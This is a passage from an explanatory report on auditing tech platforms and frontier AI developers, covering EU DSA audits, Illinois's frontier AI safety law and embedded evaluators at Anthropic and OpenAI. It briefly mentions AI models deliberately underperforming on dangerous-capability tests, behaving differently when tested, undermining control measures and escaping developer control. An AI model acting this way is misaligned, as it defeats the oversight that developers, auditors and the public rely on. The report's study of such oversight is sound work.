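Opinions on recommender systems, by contrast, improved. In 2024, between 13% and 25% were negative, depending on the rule, and in 2025 none were. KPMG credits better disclosure, but adds that many services still explain too little about how their systems weigh different factors. The rules mostly concern what a platform tells its users and which options it offers, so full compliance would not establish that the recommendations are safe.

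The systemic-risk duties bear more directly on safety, and auditors were much less sure about them. On the duty to reduce those risks, 30% of the 2025 opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. Auditors reached no conclusion in the other 17%.

### How auditors tested the algorithms

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors applied the same rules to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

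One rule requires platforms to let users change how the recommender system works for them. On YouTube, EY changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after. On Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the options existed and were easy to find. KPMG changed the options on TikTok too, but said it could not tell whether they had worked properly throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its system.

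The ban on profiling children for advertising applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta, EY accepted the age the user had typed in as the test, so the audit would treat a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither the method nor an error rate.

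Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence tended to reach more negative conclusions about the platform, while unsupported claims of success tended to accompany positive ones. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing methods. If the pattern is real, though, auditors would have an incentive to look less closely in order to please a client.

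They propose that auditors also run *algorithmic audits*, in which automated accounts imitate users. An auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old, have both watch the same videos and compare the advertisements each one receives. This would test what the platform does without relying on its own description, which can be wrong. Earlier research found that for 34% of the videos TikTok showed to accounts that had never commented on anything, it gave the reason that they had "commented on similar videos". But simulated users have problems too, and the results can depend on details such as session length.

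On page 7 of its report on YouTube, EY declines to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Some caution is reasonable, because nobody can guarantee everything a recommender system will do. But these systems are a main source of the risks that the audits are supposed to cover, and a reader who knows that the law requires reasonable assurance would not expect the auditors to exclude them.

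Holznagel also criticises the criteria. An auditor must define "promptly" before judging whether a platform acted promptly. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore used the text of the law and, where Meta had one, Meta's own definition, so Meta in effect helped to set the standard it was audited against.

The audits at least made the definitions public. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. The Facebook audit showed that this meant seven violations in a year, after which Facebook blocked the user for 24 hours. Regulators and campaigners who think that too lenient can now challenge a specific rule.

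### Why the audits are hard to compare with the Commission's findings

The European Commission investigates very large platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Its findings ought to be a good test of the auditors, because if an auditor approved something the Commission later found illegal, one of them was probably wrong.

Most auditors have avoided the test. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with them, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. Both firms argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. EY said Meta had cooperated fully, and it is always possible that someone else has better evidence. The practice followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition of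 audit firms. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicted them.

The auditors' caution is understandable, but it means they give no opinion on the duties most likely to be breached. For example, the first auditor of the Chinese marketplace AliExpress gave no conclusion on the company's systemic-risk duties. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

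X, formerly Twitter, comes closest to a real comparison. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry guidance. FTI gave X negative opinions on parts of its systemic-risk duties while the Commission was investigating the same duties. No other first-round auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on those duties. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never produced it.

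X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might disagree with them. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO's report, *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. Its opinions on the remaining duties were all positive or positive with comments, according to KPMG, but it gave X a negative opinion overall because so many investigations were open. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion.

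In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, though for other failings. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, one was the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy and which misled users into thinking that X had verified the account. The others were X's public database of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. The European Commission (2024) had published preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, six weeks before FTI finished its audit, so FTI had some indication of the problems. In its decision, the European Commission (2026) addressed X's argument based on the independent audit's conclusions about the advertising database, but still found a breach. A company evidently cannot count on its auditor's report to protect it from the regulator.

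The Commission had still not decided on X's systemic-risk duties when Albert wrote in December 2025, so FTI's harshest findings had been neither confirmed nor contradicted. After two rounds of audits, there is no good estimate of how often DSA auditors are right.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the platform

DSA auditors, like certifiers, have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Albert sees X's change of auditor as a sign of *audit capture*, in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Of the 19 services with two published audits at the time, only X and AliExpress had changed firms. Companies can switch auditors for innocent reasons, and some other EU audit laws require a switch every few years. But X replaced the most critical auditor of the first round with a firm it could expect to say nothing about the disputed duties.

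The DSA does have safeguards. An audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result. It needs proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The reports are public, so outsiders can criticise weak ones, as Holznagel and Solarova et al. have done.

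None of these rules stops a company from dismissing an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Solarova and colleagues mention stronger options, including requiring companies to rotate audit firms and funding auditors publicly. A simpler option would be to have the regulator choose the auditor and the company pay. The auditor would then have less to gain by pleasing the company, though it might become too eager to please the regulator.

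So far, auditors have issued many negative opinions to the companies that pay them. In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, saying this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning. The two negative opinions have not changed Pornhub's policy, and only a regulator or a court can make a company correct the failings an auditor publishes.

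OpenAI will soon have to undergo the same audits. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that these duties include independent audits and apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Auditors who struggled to test a ranked list of videos will find it even harder to test a system that writes a new answer every time.

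### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois requires audits of the developers themselves. Senate Bill 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of *large frontier developers*. A *frontier developer* is anyone who trains a *frontier model*, which the act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

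The Act addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The law would not help the rejected loan applicants and job seekers discussed in earlier sections.

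From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about dangerous models, how it protects model weights, how it responds to incidents and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

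The duty to hire an auditor begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The first auditors will therefore have only a short compliance record to examine.

### The auditor, the evidence and the report

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. A research group with good technical staff could also qualify if it can follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The Act does not specify a level of assurance, such as reasonable assurance.

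The Illinois law's independence rules are shorter than the EU's. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The law doesn't limit how many years the same firm can stay, require a waiting period before or after consultancy work, or prevent a developer from replacing a critical auditor, as X did. How strict the rules are could depend largely on how courts read "financial interest". An auditor that also earns large consulting fees from the developer has one in the everyday sense, but a company's lawyers might argue that the phrase means only shares or loans.

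Illinois requires the developer to let auditors see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises, restrict their note-taking and impose confidentiality. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model, both of which a good auditor would ask for.

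The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, give the reasons for them and make recommendations. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including which senior people are responsible for compliance and whether they have the power to do the job. It lists the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report and so answers for the result by name, which makes a careless approval more embarrassing.

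Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that the state might obtain one. However, the audit provisions do not give the state a clear right to obtain it.

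The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. After an accident, the report could help investigators establish what the auditor told the company and when. The Act does not require auditors to keep their working papers, which would often be better evidence of how careful the audit was.

### Fines, and no new right to sue

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident or breaking its own framework. The maximum rises to $3 million for each later violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The largest developers would hardly notice it, so the law may work mainly through publicity.

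A developer that departs from its framework commits a violation, though a bad audit is not in itself one. The auditor must describe material deviations in a report that goes to the Attorney General, so an auditor who reports honestly could supply much of the case for a fine. That gives the developer a motive to argue with its auditor over what counts as "material".

Only the Attorney General can bring a case for these penalties. The Illinois General Assembly expressly declined to let private individuals sue over violations of the Act. Someone hurt by a frontier model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the Act leaves other legal remedies alone, and could ask the court to order disclosure of the audit report. (A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, deals with developers' liability.)

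### How a developer could pass with a dangerous model

The audit covers compliance with the one section of the Act that contains the framework and publication duties. That section requires a developer to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not specify what they should be.

A hypothetical developer promises in its framework to test every new model with 200 questions about making pathogens and to add safeguards if the model gets more than 70% right. A model scores 68%, the responsible executive signs the release form, and the company publishes the score. The auditor can confirm every step and report full compliance. But the 70% threshold may be far too high, the questions may miss the skills that matter most to someone trying to make a weapon, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. An auditor who noticed any of these problems could raise it under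 internal controls, but the developer would still have kept its promise.

Holznagel complained that EY judged Meta by Meta's own definitions. Illinois law creates a similar arrangement, since the developer writes most of the criteria. The less a company promises, the easier its audit will be. It can also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the change and a justification in time.

The section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives auditors one way to assess the substance of a company's safety claims. If a company publicly called a model low-risk while its unpublished tests indicated otherwise, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to consider whether the statement was misleading. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time.

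Such an audit can be useful despite these limits, because outsiders have until now had few ways to check whether companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks. An outside reviewer could test a complaint like Robinson's about OpenAI much as an internal auditor could, by comparing past releases with the written procedure. This does not require handling the model weights, so it is cheaper and safer than a new round of dangerous-capability tests. The main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk of leaks. Companies may also make their frameworks vaguer to avoid embarrassing findings.

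A compliance review can therefore establish that the invented developer ran its 200 questions and respected its own cut-off. Judging whether that was enough requires a technical evaluation by people who understand pathogens and can test the model. Illinois requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and the developer must summarise their involvement when it releases a model. But the Act does not require any particular outside test, so outside technical evaluation depends largely on voluntary arrangements, such as those under which evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

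### The 10^26 threshold

Lawmakers used training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, because it is a single number that a developer knows before release. It may already be a poor measure. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

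"Most" allows for exceptions, and a single qualifying model makes a company a frontier developer. If Anthropic has one, its revenue is high enough that it would need a yearly audit. But the duties to publish a framework and to report on each release cover only frontier models as the Act defines them. If Kaplan's figures count later training as the Act does, most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside those duties, though Anthropic could choose to include them. A company that had never crossed the threshold would not need an audit, however capable its models were.

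The gap will probably grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations in January 2027 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in January 2028, when the audits begin, and about 2.8 × 10^24 a year later. The Act doesn't lower the threshold automatically, but the state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in a yearly report, first due by January 2029.

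Outsiders will also struggle to tell who is covered. Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers that have registered, but a company missing from it might have stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations or ignored the law. Job seekers in New York have the same difficulty with employers that post no bias audit. A threshold based on tested capabilities would match the danger more closely than one based on computing power, but people would have to agree on the tests and keep replacing them as models improved.

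### California and New York

Illinois was the third state to pass a broad law on frontier AI safety (The National Law Review, *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*, 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
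| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as largely harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. This argument is persuasive for frameworks and incident reports. It may hold for audits too, even though only Illinois requires them, since a developer is unlikely to keep looser internal controls for California than for Illinois. Regulators in all three states will also be able to read the published audit reports.

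In California and New York, an official who doubts that a developer follows its framework must start an investigation without an auditor's report. Companies still may not mislead the public about their compliance, but nobody outside the companies routinely checks it.

### The White House accord

A voluntary federal scheme could produce outside audits sooner. President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls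 are due by 31 January 2027.

On this schedule, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. Any contract signed in December will have to allow for the standards to be added later or use other criteria, such as the company's own framework. The December deadline is also only for hiring an auditor, so a company could meet it before anyone has examined anything.

The two dates leave open nearly everything that Illinois put into its statute, including what the auditor may see, how independent the firm must be, how much assurance it should give and whether the public will read the result. They also don't settle what happens to a company that receives a bad report or drops out. The January standards could answer some of these questions. But if they deal only with internal controls, a company could satisfy them while its model remained dangerous, as it could with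 the Illinois audit.

The accord could eventually affect Illinois too. The state can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal rules include substantially equivalent or stricter incident reporting and independent audits. Federal guidance based on the January standards might meet that test if it specified the auditor's duties in enough detail, but a voluntary promise to hire an auditor would not.

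## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois will require large developers to hire someone to check that they keep their promises, but not to let outsiders test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow such testing voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of its own employees. A month later OpenAI announced narrower pilots with METR and three other groups. The evaluators can read internal records and question staff, but the companies have a say in how much of what the evaluators learn is made public.

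### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, before either arrangement existed, Brundage and colleagues published four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits mainly by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can speak to | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them | Mainly one system | Possible now, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI |
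| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP would rank low on this scale, since its inspectors announced their visits and looked at what PIP had prepared for them. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that the company was not hiding anything in a similar way. At an AI developer, the auditor would probably have to know that the company is not training another model on undisclosed computers, which nobody can yet establish reliably.

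Auditors need more access at higher levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues list the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for that, which leaves open who would check the summary.

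The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to its conclusions. But people whose organisations carry out such assessments helped develop the scale, and the paper recommends more of these assessments.

### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An audit can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, examining one part and treating the result as if it covered the whole. They argue that risk comes from the combination of digital systems, computing hardware and the way the company governs itself.

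Suppose an evaluator tests a developer's coding assistant through the public website and finds that it never deletes a file without asking. The finding is correct, but engineers inside the company run the same model with the permission step switched off because it slows them down. A stronger, unreleased model is already working on the same computers. Only one manager may shut it down, and nobody covers for her when she is on holiday. The evaluator's report covers none of this, and a reader could easily conclude from it that the company has its AI under control.

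Configuration drift can lead to the same mistake over time. If the developer gives the public assistant a new tool two weeks later, the evaluator's finding may no longer apply even to the website.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a similar argument for having evaluators work inside companies. Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, but Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Apollo, no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face,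 because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the argument. The argument still holds, because an evaluator who arrives in the final week cannot find out what a model did in the previous six months unless someone hands over the records.

### How continuous verification would work

Brundage and colleagues propose continuous verification that combines periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring. A finding would lapse if one of its key assumptions stopped being true.

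For the coding assistant, the schedule might look like this.

| Date | Event | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Yearly review of who may stop a model | Governance finding stands until the next review |
| 1 March | The assistant asks permission in all 1,000 file-deletion tests | Finding stands while the model, filter and list of tools stay the same |
| 20 March | The developer adds a tool that edits cloud storage | Monitoring software detects the change, and the March finding lapses |
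| 2 April | The evaluator tests the new tool | A new finding replaces the old one |

A customer who looked up the assistant between 20 March and 2 April would learn that it had no current finding on deletions. With an ordinary certificate, the customer would still see the logo. The January finding remains valid, so the evaluator does not have to interview the managers again after a software update.

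The conditions are hard to write. If a finding lapses with every small update, it will rarely be valid and customers will stop checking it. Conditions that are too loose will miss the change that matters, as a check on the loan model's overall error rate would have done. The scheme also requires the developer to give an outsider a live feed of its settings, which a dishonest developer could falsify.

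*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research centre GovAI in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover at least how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. If major models appear about every 110 days, quarterly reports would mean roughly one for each. That would be much better than a yearly audit, but still too slow to catch a change of tools in the week it happens.

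### What Anthropic agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to take in outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what the others did. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators should have "ongoing, employee-like access" and should verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

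Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, describes how the company put this arrangement into effect with METR. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore plans to show the information to evaluators, who would share their evidence and conclusions with the public. METR's team can use internal tools and systems nearly as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team also received company equipment and desks.

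Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

METR had worked closely with developers before. According to its list of publications, a staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports. The autumn arrangement was broader and had no announced end date.

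### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement covers a different subject.

Of the projects that place outside evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI, Apollo Research's is the largest with published terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved partway through training,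 along with training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December with "a handful" of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, and it hopes to return early in 2027 for a fuller assessment.

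METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some.

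| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Company can require narrow redactions | Company can request them for confidential information, including evidence | Company can request them for any non-public information |
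| Further limits on publication | No veto | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

The last row contains the most restrictive terms. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model, it cannot publish the result. Its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released, while the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about unreleased models, although studying them is a main reason for working inside a developer.

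Apollo cannot publish a claim solely on an OpenAI employee's word. If a researcher tells the team over lunch that a safety test was skipped, Apollo has to find proof independently or ask OpenAI for a formal statement, called an *attestation*, before publishing this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and most auditors would want a second source anyway. But it also means that whether a true but poorly documented fact becomes public can depend on OpenAI's agreement.

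OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which reports on the principles the company published in September. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding about bad management, which nobody can exploit in the same way.

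### Money, conflicts and who can end it

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary desks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. These arrangements avoid the most obvious weakness of the DSA audits, in which the platform pays the auditor. Donors fund METR, which reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

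Even an unpaid evaluator can become dependent on frontier companies if its reputation rests on having access to them, because a company can withdraw that access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company could end its work, but there are few others it could turn to.

Goodfire has a more conventional potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward to assess a client that might one day buy the firm. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods when people move in either direction between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend such cooling-off periods.

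Each company also has some control over who comes in and what they see. OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or go to the committee directly if that fails. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

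The OpenAI pilots expire after a few weeks or months. Anthropic's arrangement is supposed to continue, but it depends on a promise. Dismissing METR would embarrass Anthropic, and the White House accord, which both companies signed, commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but not to keeping any particular one.

### Which level each arrangement reaches

METR has the kind of access at Anthropic that AAL-2 requires, but AAL-2 also calls for a broader look at company-level risk than METR has taken. Its longest piece of work so far dealt only with how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The arrangement therefore falls between the first and second levels, and could reach the second if the six evaluators also examine security, misuse and how Anthropic makes decisions.

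The Transluce pilot is good work but only AAL-1, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI selects most of the material. Apollo's goes further by following models through training and internal use, but it covers only one kind of danger. METR's work at OpenAI is similarly deep and narrow. Even together, the pilots concentrate on models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

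Goodfire hardly fits on the scale. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and ISO counts a hired expert's checks as first-party when the client controls them. The work is no less useful to OpenAI for that, but outsiders should not count it as an audit.

### METR's two reviews of one report

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it.

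Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also noted from its earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the research alone.

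METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it.

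Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to match them. METR published both reviews with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to rely on the first, which judged the report as originally submitted. This is a sensible way to handle a common problem. A company should be able to correct factual mistakes before a review appears, but if it can also repair its arguments, readers won't learn how weak the original ones were unless they can compare both reviews, as they can here.

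METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report depends heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public cannot see, and that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave these out.

### The November assessment and its missing evidence

METR's next assessment drew on much more inside information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the six-person arrangement, so the assessment is only partly a result of that arrangement.

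METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

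METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In an interview, one researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more of them. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait a week for a training run.

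The report opens with a notice about redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

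That right matters a good deal, because without it a reader could have assumed that the visible evidence was all there was, and either dismissed METR's conclusion as poorly supported or trusted it for the wrong reasons. But other experts still cannot see the hidden evidence, although it is the kind they could help with most. METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to put it together.

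Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on more capable models, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying they covered commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to speed up. This reason is plausible and partly about safety, since Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, but it also suits Anthropic's business. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

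METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of data that Anthropic has removed.

News coverage left out some of the remaining caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair headline but doesn't indicate that the figure might be 1.3 times.

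### The public and private versions of a risk report

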